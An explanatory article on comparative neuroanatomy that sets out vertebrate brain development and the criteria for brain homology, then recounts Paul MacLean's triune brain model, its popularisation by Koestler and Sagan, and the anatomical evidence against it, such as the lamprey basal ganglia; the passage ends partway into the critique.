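# The triune brain, comparative neuroanatomy and the division of the brain into learning and steering parts

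## Which parts make up a vertebrate brain, and how are they compared across species?

Comparative neuroanatomy is the study of how the brains of different animals resemble one another, how they differ, and how those similarities and differences evolved. Outsiders mostly encounter the field through the triune brain, a model by the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean that comparative neuroanatomists reject. In this model, the human brain consists of a reptilian, an old-mammalian and a new-mammalian layer that arose in that order. A newer proposal, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch during an animal's lifetime and parts that genes mostly specify and that steer the learning. Judging either proposal requires knowing the main parts of the brain and how biologists decide that a part of one animal's brain is the same as a part of another's.

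### From neural tube to adult brain

Every vertebrate brain begins as the front end of a hollow tube that runs along the back of the embryo. The rest of this neural tube becomes the spinal cord. The front end swells into three bulges, which from back to front are the hindbrain, the midbrain and the forebrain. *New perspective on the regionalization of the anterior forebrain in Osteichthyes* says that most research on brain development starts from these three, but cites a study suggesting that the three-bulge stage is not universal among vertebrates. In the classical account, the three bulges then become five. The hindbrain divides into the medulla at the rear and, ahead of it, a region that forms the pons and the cerebellum. The midbrain does not divide. The forebrain divides into the telencephalon, at the front, and a region behind it that contains the thalamus and the hypothalamus.

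In an adult mammal, networks in the medulla generate the rhythm of breathing and the sequence of muscle contractions in swallowing. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022), in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, report that breathing stops in both mammals and lampreys (jawless, eel-shaped fish) when experimenters inactivate the small group of cells that drives it. The cerebellum adjusts the timing and accuracy of movement. The roof of the midbrain, the tectum (called the superior colliculus in mammals), contains a map of the space around the animal. It turns the eyes and head towards things or moves the body out of their way. Deeper in the midbrain, the periaqueductal grey triggers freezing and flight. The midbrain and hindbrain, without the cerebellum, make up the brainstem.

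The thalamus passes information from every sense except smell to the cortex, which would receive no visual or auditory input without it. The hypothalamus keeps internal conditions such as temperature, water and energy within bounds. *Patterns of hypothalamic regionalization in amphibians and reptiles* describes it as the main forebrain territory for this regulation, known as homeostasis.

The telencephalon has a roof, the pallium, and a floor, the subpallium. In mammals the dorsal (upper) part of the pallium forms the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that covers most of the human brain and takes part in perception, planning and voluntary movement. Other parts of the pallium form the hippocampus, which stores memories of events and facts, and the olfactory cortex, which handles smell. The subpallium forms most of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select an animal's next action.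 The amygdala, which is important in fear and other emotions, comes only partly from the pallium.

These one-line descriptions are crude, since most behaviour uses many parts at once. Suryanarayana and colleagues roughly divide the work between circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem, which can produce each basic movement by themselves, and the forebrain, which fits the movement to the animal's needs and goals.

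### What "subcortical" covers

Much writing about the brain uses a simpler division, between the cortex and everything "subcortical". The word means only "not cortex", and authors disagree about which structures it covers. *A review of visual sustained attention* counts the brainstem, midbrain, cerebellum, basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus and limbic nuclei, including the amygdala, as subcortical. *Representations and decodability of diverse cognitive functions*, a brain-imaging study, excludes the cerebellum from the "subcortex" but includes the hippocampus. Yet the hippocampus develops from the pallium, as the neocortex does, and many anatomists class it as a kind of cortex.

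A larger problem is that the parts on any such list have different embryonic origins. The basal ganglia develop in the telencephalon, beside the future cortex. The thalamus and hypothalamus develop in other parts of the forebrain, and the medulla develops at the far end of the brain, next to the spinal cord. By origin, the basal ganglia are therefore closer to the cortex than to the medulla, and part of the amygdala develops from the same embryonic tissue as the cortex. The word "subcortical" is useful in imaging studies for separating deep structures from the surface sheet, but it is useless as an evolutionary category because the parts it covers do not form a single system, and a part's position below the cortex is no evidence that the part is older.

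### The vertebrate family tree

To support claims about which brain parts are old and which are new, biologists need a dated tree of species. They estimate the dates by counting differences between the DNA of living species and converting the counts into time using fossils of known age. *The Evolution of Tau Phosphorylation and Interactions*, a paper on a protein found in nerve cells, gives a set of dates from TimeTree, a database of such estimates.

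| Living group | Split from the line leading to mammals (million years ago) |
|---|---|
| Lampreys and hagfishes (jawless fishes) | 615 |
| Sharks, rays and chimaeras (cartilaginous fishes) | 473 |
| Ray-finned fishes, such as salmon and zebrafish | 435 |
| Frogs, salamanders and other amphibians | 352 |
| Reptiles and birds | 312 |

These dates are less certain than they look. Suryanarayana and colleagues date the lamprey branch to about 560 million years ago, while *The variable lymphocyte receptor B system*, a recent article on lamprey immunity, gives about 500 million. In *Hagfish genome elucidates vertebrate whole-genome duplication events and their evolutionary consequences*, Yu, Ren and colleagues (2024) estimated the date from two occasions when an ancestor's entire genome doubled. Jawless fishes share the first doubling with jawed vertebrates but lack the second. The team dates the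 first to the early Cambrian and the second to the late Cambrian or the very beginning of the Ordovician, so the split should fall between them, roughly 540 to 480 million years ago. That would make the estimates of 615 and 560 million years too old.

The dates at the bottom of the table are even less certain. Mammals, reptiles and birds together form the amniotes, and the earliest split among them separated the mammal line from the line of reptiles and birds. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) gives a median date of 319 million years ago for this split, based on 30 molecular studies. It then describes footprints on a sandstone slab from Victoria, Australia, between about 354 and 359 million years old. They were made by a clawed, five-toed animal that was most probably an early member of the reptile line. If this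 is right, the split is at least 35 to 40 million years older than the fossil record had suggested, and the amphibian branch, which must be older still, also moves back. The argument depends heavily on the claws, because nearly all amniotes have them and no known close relative outside the group does, although a few frogs and salamanders have independently evolved claws or hardened toe tips.

Including more DNA does not always improve an estimate of when groups split. In the preprint *Genomic Distortion of Jawed Vertebrate Phylogeny*, which has a tree of 540 species, Brownstein, Yang and colleagues (2026) recalculated the age of the last common ancestor of living ray-finned fishes after leaving out gars, bowfins, sturgeons and paddlefishes, whose DNA changes unusually slowly. The new estimate was tens of millions of years younger. None of these corrections changes the order in which the groups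 in the table branched off, and that order matters most for comparing brains.

Lizards and mammals both descend from an early amniote that lived well over 300 million years ago and was neither a lizard nor a mammal. Since then, both lines have had the same amount of time to change. A living lizard is therefore a very distant cousin of mammals, and dissecting one cannot show what their common ancestor's brain was like. The animals commonly called reptiles are not all one another's closest relatives. In the tree by Brownstein and colleagues, the closest living relatives of crocodiles are birds, followed by turtles, so a crocodile is more closely related to a sparrow than to a lizard.

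Diagrams can mislead here too. In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, Paul Cisek (2019) prints a tree whose right-hand edge looks like a ladder of species leading up to humans. He warns in the caption that this is only an effect of how he arranged the branches. Rotating the branches at any fork removes the ladder without changing the relationships.

Biologists can infer what an ancestor had by comparing several branches. If lampreys, sharks and mice all have a structure, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had it. If only mammals have it, as with the six-layered neocortex, it probably arose on the mammal line after the split from reptiles and birds, although the other lines could in principle have lost it. Lampreys are useful because their branch split off early, but like lizards, they are not preserved ancestors. The lamprey line reaches back to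 the Ordovician, yet *Phylogenomic resolution of lampreys* puts the last common ancestor of all living lampreys at only about 94 million years ago. Some of their simplicity is probably recent too. *Reconstruction of proto-vertebrate, proto-cyclostome and proto-gnathostome genomes* cites evidence that lampreys and hagfishes each became simpler independently, from an ancestor with a more complex body, so a structure that lampreys lack may have been lost on their line.

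### Homology, convergence and levels

Biologists call structures in two species homologous when both species inherited them from a common ancestor. Homologous structures need not look alike; an elephant's trunk and a whale's blowhole, for example, are both noses. Before Darwin's theory of evolution, the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". Biologists added common ancestry to the definition after Darwin, but as Faunes, Botelho and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the hodological criterion for homology*, this did not solve the practical problem of how to establish that two organs are the same.

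Convergence is similarity that evolved separately. Insects and bats both have wings, and no ancestor of the two did.

The wings of bats and birds contain the same series of bones: one in the upper arm, two in the forearm, then wrist and fingers. Both groups inherited these bones from the early amniotes, which used them for walking. The flying surfaces evolved separately, long after the two lines had split. A bat's is a membrane of skin across very long fingers, while a bird's consists of feathers on the forearm and a reduced, partly fused hand. McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, conclude that the wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs of tetrapods (the four-limbed vertebrates) but not as wings at any level. Whether the two wings are homologous therefore depends on whether they are compared as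 forelimbs or as wings.

Claims that brain parts are homologous also need to state the level of comparison. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* (Puelles and Garcia-Calero, 2026) discusses the pretectum, a small region between the thalamus and the midbrain. Suppose the pretectum has three more nuclei (clusters of nerve cells) in mammals than in birds. The nuclei cannot all be matched one to one, but the pretectum as a whole can still be homologous, because in both animals it grows from the same patch of the neural tube under similar genes. Puelles and Garcia-Calero call this field homology. Critics find the idea too vague, and they have a point, since almost anything can be made homologous with something at a broad enough level. Stating the level each time addresses this problem. Much of the dispute over whether birds and reptiles have a counterpart of the mammalian cortex is about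 the level at which the parts are compared.

### Evidence for homology in the brain

Brains do not fossilise, and casts of the inside of a skull preserve an outline at best, so nearly all the evidence comes from living animals. Researchers compare where a brain part lies in the embryo, which genes are active as it develops, what it connects to, and which cell types it contains.

Puelles and Garcia-Calero give most weight to position and compare only parts that occupy the same place in the general plan of the vertebrate brain. Cisek's work suggests looking for these parts in embryos, because later steps of development rely on earlier ones. A mutation that alters an early step usually wrecks what follows, so early stages stay similar across species for a very long time. Birds were thought to lack a claustrum, a thin sheet of cells deep beneath part of the mammalian cortex. In one success for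 the method, Puelles and Garcia-Calero report a counterpart at the matching site in the bird's pallium, where the cells express the same marker gene but lie just under the brain's surface. The method's weakness is that it requires an agreed map, and there isn't one for the forebrain. Manning, Chinnaiya and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving forebrain developmental organisation by analysis of differential growth patterns*, tracked dyed cells in chick embryos and argued against the widely used map that groups the hypothalamus with the telencephalon.

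Gene activity helps to identify a region after growth has bent and stretched it beyond recognition, but a single gene is weak evidence. *Pax6* takes part in building the eyes of vertebrates and those of squid and octopuses, yet McCune and Schimenti explain that the common ancestor of the two groups had no such camera-like eye. The gene is older than both kinds of eye, and each line came to use it for them separately. A whole network of interacting genes is stronger evidence, just as a long shared passage is better evidence of copying than a shared word. Biologists still have to check on the family tree that the network and the structure go back to the same ancestor.

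Researchers have traditionally compared adult brains by their connections. In both lampreys and mammals, nerve fibres carry a map of the visual field from the eye to the thalamus, and other fibres carry it on to the pallium. Suryanarayana and colleagues treat these pathways as comparable. But a region's connections can change while the region stays the same, and the claustrum may well have different connections in birds than in mammals. Faunes and colleagues object to the now common habit of treating gene expression as the best criterion. They blame this habit on an overly gene-centred view of living things.

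The newest evidence comes from cell types. Researchers measure which genes are active in thousands of single cells, sort the cells into groups, and look for matching groups in another species. These matches can be very specific, but they can also come from convergence. In many vertebrates, inhibitory cells born in the subpallium migrate into the pallium, so a study that records only where a cell ends up can assign it to the wrong origin. Puelles and Garcia-Calero complain that much single-cell work looks for similar functions and neglects where and when each cell type arises.

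The four kinds of evidence often disagree. *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues* describes a region of the chick's pallium that, like the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex, sends output to lower parts of the brain. Of six genes that mark those layers in mammals, two had expression patterns in the chick that fitted this wiring and four did not. When a proposed match turns out to be convergence, Puelles and Garcia-Calero advise using the nearest larger region for which the homology still holds. Here that would mean calling both the chick region and the mammalian layers pallium, and leaving open whether their output cells have a common origin.

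## What did Paul MacLean's triune brain claim?

Paul MacLean (1913–2007) trained as a physician, and his model of the brain grew out of work with patients. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, he recalls a private practice in Seattle after the Second World War in which thorough examinations often turned up only psychological symptoms. He had no idea where in the brain such symptoms arose. In 1947 he took up a fellowship at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, where he slid electrodes through patients' noses to record electrical activity near the underside of the brain. With a colleague, A. Arellano, he examined 12 people with psychomotor epilepsy, a form of the illness that usually comes without convulsions and can begin with a surge of emotion. Standard scalp recordings had found nothing unusual in any of them, but the new recordings showed abnormal spikes in most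 of them, and the spikes were largest at the electrodes closest to the hippocampus.

The hippocampus was an odd place to find the source of an emotion, because textbooks since the 1890s had assigned it and the cortex around it to smell. MacLean found an explanation in a 1937 paper by James Papez, an anatomist at Cornell University. Papez proposed that emotion builds up in the hippocampus, and that signals then travel to the mammillary bodies, at the rear of the hypothalamus, through the front of the thalamus, and to the cingulate gyrus, a long fold of cortex on the inner face of each hemisphere. He thought a person feels the emotion when the signals arrive there, much as a person sees when signals from the eye reach the visual cortex. Papez had pieced this circuit together from published anatomy and case reports and had not tested it.

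In 1949 MacLean extended the circuit into a theory of what he called the visceral brain. He argued that the old cortex in and around the hippocampus, which all mammals have, receives signals from every sense and from the internal organs and combines them into feelings. He thought this cortex was too primitive to put the feelings into words, which would explain why patients with psychosomatic illness struggle to describe theirs. In his view, thinking takes place in the newest part of the brain, while feeling remains under the control of "a relatively crude and primitive system". The theory already included a new layer that thinks, an old layer that feels, and evolutionary age as the explanation for the conflict between them, which together make up most of the later model.

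Physiologists misunderstood the name, since to them "visceral" referred only to glands and hollow organs. In 1952 MacLean replaced it with "limbic system", a term still in use. He took "limbic" from the French anatomist Paul Broca, who in 1878 had described a ring of cortex bordering the brainstem and named it the great limbic lobe. Broca found the ring in a wide range of mammals and concluded that all mammals have it. He ranked it below the rest of the cortex, calling it the *cerveau brutal*, or animal brain, and the rest the *cerveau intellectuel*. MacLean's limbic system consisted of the limbic cortex and the deeper structures directly connected to it, including the hypothalamus, to which the limbic cortex sends thick bundles of fibres.

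Anatomists had divided the brain by evolutionary age before MacLean. Early in the twentieth century, the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger separated an old brain, shared by all vertebrates, from a new brain, chiefly the cortex, that grew on top of it. In *Lucky Triune Brain. Chronicles of Paul D. MacLean's Neuro-Catchword*, the historian Claudio Pogliano traces the habit of arranging the nervous system in evolutionary stages back to Victorian writers such as the philosopher Herbert Spencer and the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson.

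### From two brains to three

In talks in the mid-1950s, MacLean still described two brains. Pogliano, who worked through MacLean's archive, finds the first mention of the reptilian brain in 1959, in a discussion with the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie. MacLean had not yet settled which structures it included. In a lecture at Johns Hopkins University in January 1965, he listed the midbrain, the basal ganglia and much of the reticular system, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. The lecture came with what seems to be the first drawing of the three layers.

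By the early 1970s MacLean had narrowed the reptilian part to the basal ganglia. In his autobiography he reasons that whatever directs an animal's behaviour must be in the forebrain, because earlier experiments had shown that the lower brainstem and spinal cord can produce movement but are like a vehicle without a driver. He believed that reptiles and birds have only a small and primitive cortex. That left the basal ganglia, which are similar in structure and chemistry across reptiles, birds and mammals. The chemical similarity is real. A stain for the enzyme cholinesterase marks much of the basal ganglia in animals from reptiles to primates, and the same structures glow under a technique that reveals dopamine. The weak step is ruling out the cortex, because it assumes that reptiles and birds have nothing else in the forebrain that could do the cortex's work.

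Many popular accounts identify the reptilian brain with the brainstem instead of the basal ganglia. Fischer's *Triune Brain*, for instance, lists the three parts as brain stem, limbic system and neocortex. MacLean's 1965 list may have encouraged this, but the substitution changes his mature model. The basal ganglia, like the cortex, belong to the telencephalon. The mature model treats the lower brainstem as part of the vehicle that the reptilian brain drives.

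MacLean added the word "triune" last. He gave three lectures at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, in February 1969, and press reports left the impression that three separate brains govern human behaviour. To rule this out, he chose a word that means three-in-one. The lectures were published in *A Triune Concept of the Brain and Behaviour* (MacLean, 1973), and titles such as "Man's Limbic Brain and the Psychoses" show how much he was still writing for psychiatrists. He gave his fullest account in *The Triune Brain in Evolution* (1990), which is almost 700 pages long.

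### What each part contained and did

The table combines the anatomy in MacLean's autobiography, where he cites the 1990 book, with the behaviour he assigned to each part in his papers.

| Part | Structures | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reptilian complex ("R-complex") | Caudate nucleus and putamen; globus pallidus; nucleus accumbens and olfactory tubercle; some small neighbouring cell groups | Choosing a home site, defending territory, hunting, mating, forming social hierarchies, displays, daily routines |
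| Old mammalian brain (limbic system) | Limbic cortex, including the hippocampus and cingulate gyrus; the amygdala; the hypothalamus and other directly connected structures | Emotional feeling; feeding, fighting and self-protection; sex; care of young |
| New mammalian brain | Neocortex | Dealing with the outside world, language, calculation, abstract thought, planning |

Every structure named in the top row is part of the basal ganglia or lies against them. MacLean compiled the list of reptilian behaviour by watching animals. He counted about 25 behaviours shared by reptiles, birds and mammals, and sorted them into daily routines and displays that animals use to greet, threaten, court or submit to one another. In its daily routine, a lizard emerges cautiously in the morning, basks, hunts, is inactive for a while and then returns to its roost.

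MacLean further divided the limbic system into three regions. *The Brain's Generation Gap* (1973) reports that electrically stimulating one region in cats and monkeys produced feeding, fighting and self-protection, and that stimulating a neighbouring region produced erections and other sexual responses. The third region, which includes the cingulate gyrus, has its main pathway outside the smell system and is largest in humans. Other researchers had found that destroying the cingulate cortex of rats disrupted maternal behaviour. MacLean came to see the third region as the source of nursing, calls between mother and young, and play, the behaviours he thought most separate mammals from reptiles.

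MacLean had much less evidence for his claims about people. He suspected that the reptilian complex contributes to compulsion, ritual, prejudice, deception, imitation and lawyers' respect for precedent. In the 1973 paper, he presents these ideas as hypotheses and rhetorical questions, supported mostly by anecdotes. He reports that he could not get an iguana's attention at a zoo until he held a sketch of a lizard's outline up to the window, and the iguana came over and displayed. He then wondered whether cubist painting appeals to people for a similar reason, but none of his experiments tested ideas like this.

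### "Somewhat independently"

MacLean wrote repeatedly that the three parts are not autonomous. They have extensive connections, and he thought each gains information from the exchange. He also compared them to three computers, each with its own intelligence, memory, sense of time and control of movement, and said they are "capable of functioning somewhat independently".

His main evidence again came from epilepsy. Seizures that start in the limbic cortex tend to spread within the limbic system and leave the neocortex alone. MacLean called this split a "schizophysiology" and suggested that it might explain why people feel one thing and think another. He added that the conflict sometimes helps a person overcome an otherwise impossible obstacle. But seizures spread along nerve connections, so their path shows only that limbic structures are densely wired to one another, not that a healthy brain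 contains two minds in conflict. He also argued that the two older parts cannot communicate with the neocortex in words, which is plausible but would be equally true of the spinal cord.

MacLean also proposed that the reptilian complex stores habits that an animal first acquires through the limbic system and neocortex, so the parts do not divide neatly into instinct and learning. For example, a pianist who has learned a piece by heart can play it almost as if by instinct, and may stumble when stopping to think about how to play it. Popular versions of the model, in which the reptilian complex supplies only primitive urges, usually leave out this storage of learned habits.

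Nearly any observation fits the phrase "somewhat independently", because conflict between thought and feeling can be counted as independence and smooth cooperation as three-in-one. MacLean didn't specify how much interaction between the parts would contradict his model, and he left how they work together to future research.

### The lesion experiments

MacLean's experiments on display were much more exact than this. He used squirrel monkeys, small South American primates, of a variety he called "gothic" because the pale patch around each eye rises to a point. When a gothic male sees its reflection in a mirror, it calls, spreads a thigh and shows an erection, as it does when it threatens a rival or courts a female. The behaviour is innate. MacLean's colleague Detlev Ploog found that an infant born in isolation displays to another monkey as early as its second day. MacLean tested 105 monkeys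 throughout the year in sets of 30 trials, and the display appeared 82 per cent of the time. This gave him a steady baseline for measuring the effect of removing brain tissue.

He then made lesions in more than 115 animals. Removing large parts of the limbic system or neocortex on both sides often had no visible effect on the display. After damage to the globus pallidus, however, monkeys might show no inclination to display for weeks or months. Some could still defend themselves and even overpower the dominant animal in a colony, so they were not weak or generally passive. According to a US National Institutes of Health project summary reproduced by the grants database Grantome, the critical site was more specifically the pallidum's internal segment and the pathways leaving it.

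The result shows that the display depends on the pallidum, but not that the basal ganglia contain the program for it. The pallidum's internal segment is one of the main outputs through which the basal ganglia influence the rest of the brain, and the basal ganglia constantly receive signals from the cortex. Damage to this segment therefore cuts off both the basal ganglia's influence and the cortex's contribution to it along this route. MacLean became more cautious in his interpretation. In 1973 he suggested that the reptilian complex might be part of a "neural repository" for innate behaviour, but in his autobiography he describes the pallidal site as a place where several neural systems converge.

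The lizard experiment, which he ran with Neil Greenberg, had a cleverer design because each animal could serve as its own comparison. The optic nerves of the green anole cross almost completely, so each eye sends nearly all its signals to the opposite half of the brain. Greenberg and MacLean damaged one side only, then covered one eye at a time and let the lizard see a rival male in the next enclosure. When the lizards used the eye that supplied the damaged side, only those with lesions in the reptilian complex failed to give their challenge display. Lesions elsewhere had no such effect, even in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large mass in the pallium of reptiles and birds. If a lizard still displays when it uses its other eye, it can still make the movements. The lesion has instead broken the link between seeing a rival and responding, a link that runs through the basal ganglia.

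In the hamster study, published in 1981, Murphy, MacLean and Hamilton tested what an animal can do without a neocortex. They removed the neocortex from newborn hamsters and left the limbic system and basal ganglia intact. According to MacLean, the animals developed normally, kept to the usual daily routine and showed every form of behaviour typical of hamsters. Pogliano adds that they played, mated and reared young, but that mothers cared for their young notably less well when the surgery also destroyed a large part of the cingulate cortex.

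This is good evidence that a hamster does not need its neocortex for its basic repertoire. It is weaker evidence about the intact brain, because the neocortex was removed at birth and the remaining tissue could adjust throughout development. A normal hamster's neocortex could still take part in all these activities. The animals also kept their limbic cortex.

MacLean's evidence from humans was less direct. He relied on a study by Caine and colleagues of 18 patients with Huntington's disease, which damages the caudate nucleus and putamen. In his reading, one of the earliest symptoms was an inability to start and carry through a daily routine, although Caine's team had not used the word "routine". One patient, a dentist, could no longer follow the steps of filling a tooth. That fits the idea that the basal ganglia store habits, but filling a tooth is a learned skill rather than a behavior inherited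 from reptiles. Huntington's disease also damages the cortex, so we can't tell from the symptoms which structure was responsible.

None of this work could show when a brain part arose. A lesion shows what a structure contributes in a living animal, but whether the animal needs the structure doesn't indicate how old it is. Hamsters, for example, can live without their eyes, which are far older than mammals. Dating a structure requires comparing branches of the family tree, and the lizard and monkey results allow one such comparison. If both animals need their basal ganglia for displays, their common ancestor may have too, unless the two lines came to use them this way separately. By that reasoning, though, the basal ganglia are no more reptilian than mammalian. The comparison also doesn't show whether the ancestor had a forerunner of the neocortex.

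The order of the layers therefore came from an assumption about ancestors. MacLean knew that no living reptile belongs to the line that led to mammals. He chose lizards because an early fossil from that line resembled a monitor lizard so closely in its skeleton and hearing apparatus that palaeontologists named it *Varanosaurus*, after the monitors. But a similar skeleton does not guarantee a similar forebrain. He had even less evidence for the old mammalian layer. Since reptiles have only a rudimentary cortex, he wrote in 1973, "we must presume" that the primitive cortex expanded in the lost forms between reptiles and mammals.

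### Koestler and Sagan

MacLean met the writer Arthur Koestler at a Smithsonian Institution celebration in 1965. Koestler was looking for a biological explanation of human destructiveness, and in 1966 he wrote to MacLean that evolution had "slipped up" by providing too few feedback circuits. His book *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) has a chapter of about thirty pages called "The Three Brains". According to Pogliano, Koestler presented *Homo sapiens* as a biological freak whose brain had grown too fast, with poor coordination between its old and new parts leaving the species with a streak of insanity.

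MacLean had suggested that thought and feeling sometimes conflict. Koestler treated this as a defect in the human species and used it to explain war and mass delusion. No experiment had shown a shortage of connections between the limbic system and neocortex, and MacLean described the three parts as extensively interconnected in his own papers. Even so, MacLean praised Koestler's manuscript as a remarkable synthesis and later cited Koestler in his work. He was more hopeful than Koestler, though, because he thought the links between the cingulate and prefrontal cortex give people their capacity for empathy.

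The astronomer Carl Sagan heard MacLean lecture in Philadelphia in December 1971 and wrote to him the following February, comparing the three brains to Freud's id, ego and superego and to Plato's image of a charioteer with two horses. Sagan built a chapter of *The Dragons of Eden* (1977) on the comparison, and the book won a Pulitzer Prize in 1978. He later used the model more crudely. In a 1981 lecture at West Point, he extended a tentative hypothesis about territory and display to politics, locating the enemy of freedom in the reptilian complex and equating its functions with the authoritarian personality. He told MacLean in a letter that social progress involves all three parts, but that the reptilian complex tends to be the least helpful. MacLean did not object to the West Point lecture and wrote back that Sagan was making him believe in heroes again.

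MacLean had supplied much of the imagery himself. In lectures in 1960 he told audiences that a psychiatrist who asks a patient to lie on the couch is asking him to lie beside a horse and a crocodile, and on New Year's Day 1971 he explained the three brains to readers of *The New York Times*. Around 1990, John Durant, a British professor of the public understanding of science, told a workshop that the triune brain was probably the most influential idea in postwar brain science, at least with the public. MacLean, who was in the room, replied that one of the worst things that can happen to anyone is for the popular media to discover them.

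## Why do comparative neuroanatomists reject the triune brain?

Anton Reiner, who has compared the basal ganglia of birds and mammals, reviewed *The Triune Brain in Evolution* in *Science* in 1990. A reader's comment on *Psychologists don't really believe that, do they?* (2020), a blog post by the biologist PZ Myers, quotes Reiner's summary of the model: the basal ganglia, limbic system and neocortex evolved in succession, and each stayed in place when the next appeared. Anatomists can check each of these historical claims separately. Popular versions add that species form a ladder, and that emotion and reason are located in different layers.

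### The textbook version

The best-known recent criticism of the model is *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), by the psychologists Cesario and Johnson and the biologist Eisthen. They argue that much of psychology still wrongly teaches that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones, and that these newer structures gave animals more complex minds, more flexible behaviour and eventually language. They write that neurobiologists abandoned this view long ago, and that researchers who study the evolution of nervous systems unanimously agree it is wrong.

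To find out how common the errors are, they sampled 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Salon's *No, you don’t have a “lizard brain”* reports that 14 of the books mentioned brain evolution and that 12 of those (86 per cent) contained at least one error. A single inaccuracy was enough for a book to be counted, and the sample covers only part of the field, although the team writes as if it covered all of it.

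They quote the most widely used textbook, by David Myers and Nathan DeWall, among others. It describes sharks as primitive animals whose brains mainly regulate survival. In its account, rodents have a more complex brain that allows emotion and better memory, and humans have one that allows foresight. It then compares the brain to a landscape, with "new brain systems built on top of the old".

Cesario and colleagues are less careful in describing MacLean's own model. In one passage they put the basal ganglia and the limbic system together in the reptilian brain, and in another they say the reptilian complex controls breathing. MacLean's mature model does neither. They criticize the version that psychologists teach, and some of their criticism does not apply to the version MacLean published.

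### A ladder of species

*Triune brain myth*, an online note to Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, traces the idea of a sequence from shark to rodent to human back to Aristotle, who ranked all species from simple to complex. But neither a living shark nor a living lizard is an early stage of a rodent, and the shark's brain does not match the textbook description very well either. Suryanarayana and colleagues note that the shark pallium, like the mammalian neocortex, has cells that send their output down to the brain's motor centres.

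MacLean avoided the crudest form of this mistake, but his language often suggested a ladder. *Goodbye Lizard Brain* quotes him as writing that "Frugal Nature in developing her paragon threw nothing away", which makes humans the goal of evolution. Specialists make this mistake too. *Circuits Regulating Pleasure and Happiness* reviews connections among the amygdala, hippocampus and habenula (a small structure next to the thalamus). It matches the brains of living fishes, amphibians and reptiles to those of successive human ancestors, although these animals are our distant cousins.

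A ladder also leaves out brains that became more elaborate on other branches. Demski and Beaver (2022) studied the squirrelfish, a large-eyed coral reef fish, in *The Cytoarchitecture of the Tectal-Related Pallium of Squirrelfish, Holocentrus sp*. Two visual areas of its pallium are unusually large. In one, which they call "cortex-like", a surface layer of small and medium-sized cells sends signals to larger cells underneath, which connect back to the tectum. Squirrelfish are ray-finned fishes, so this expansion happened after their lineage split from ours.

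### New parts on top of old ones

Cesario and colleagues use a diagram to make the point that all vertebrates have a hindbrain, a midbrain and a forebrain, and that evolution changed the size and form of these divisions without adding large new ones. This threefold division is real, but it doesn't support MacLean's model, because his reptilian, old-mammalian and new-mammalian parts all belong to the forebrain.

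The cerebellum comes closest to being an exception. According to Suryanarayana and colleagues, lampreys have only a thin rim of tissue where sharks have a well-developed cerebellum. The cerebellum may have grown mainly after the lamprey line branched off, or lampreys may have lost most of theirs. Either way, it is part of the hindbrain and was well developed long before reptiles existed. New structures have appeared at every level of the nervous system, including the spinal cord, where the evolution of limbs added a column of motor nerve cells that lampreys lack.

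Cisek explains that this should be expected because a change must not disrupt the later steps of development. Separate brain systems must therefore have differentiated from what was once a single system. An embryo would be unlikely to change by adding a finished new part to an untouched old one.

### The basal ganglia of lampreys

MacLean called the basal ganglia reptilian because reptiles, birds and mammals share them. Fishes have them too, as Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out, and evidence from lampreys shows how old the basal ganglia's circuits are.

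In mammals, the basal ganglia start a movement by ceasing to inhibit it. Their output cells, in the inner part of the globus pallidus and in part of the substantia nigra, fire constantly and release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, onto the centres in the midbrain and brainstem that produce walking, eye movements, swallowing and other actions. The input structure is the striatum, which includes the caudate nucleus and putamen. In the direct pathway, some cells in the striatum silence the output cells for one movement, which lets that movement begin. In the indirect pathway, other cells in the striatum act through the outer pallidum and the subthalamic nucleus to strengthen the inhibition.

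Dopamine makes cells of the direct pathway easier to excite by acting on their D1 receptors, and cells of the indirect pathway harder to excite by acting on their D2 receptors. More dopamine therefore makes it easier to start moving, and people with Parkinson's disease, who have too little, have difficulty starting to move.

Researchers knew by the 1990s that lampreys have a striatum, but as late as 2005 some reported that lampreys have no pallidum. In 2011 Marcus Stephenson-Jones, Sten Grillner and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm described one. Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones summarise the group's findings from tracing connections and recording from cells in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia* (2013). The lamprey striatum contains the same two kinds of output cell, one with D1 receptors and one with D2 receptors. The D1 cells project directly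 to the output structures, and the D2 cells project to the outer pallidum, which connects to a subthalamic nucleus. The final output cells use GABA and are active at rest. Ericsson, Stephenson-Jones and colleagues found in *Dopamine Differentially Modulates the Excitability of Striatal Neurons* (2013) that dopamine affects the two kinds of striatal cell differently in lampreys as well.

The match extends to individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. When the group sent a train of pulses from the pallium to the striatum, each pulse added to the effect of the previous one. A train from the thalamus produced a large first response and then smaller ones. Rodents show the same difference between the two pathways.

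Before the lamprey discovery, biologists had thought the arrangement was a feature of four-limbed vertebrates. Wullimann (2011) concluded in *Basal Ganglia*, a commentary on the discovery, that it must be far older. Convergence is a poor explanation, because two lineages would have had to evolve the same cell types, transmitters, receptors, pathways and synaptic behaviour independently. One laboratory produced most of the lamprey data, which is a reason for some caution, but work on bony fishes supports the same conclusion. The basal ganglia existed well over a hundred million years before the first reptile.

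### The limbic system

Parts of MacLean's old mammalian brain are older than mammals too. All vertebrates have a hypothalamus. The part of the pallium that forms the hippocampus in mammals is also present in reptiles and birds, so the common ancestor of amniotes probably had it.

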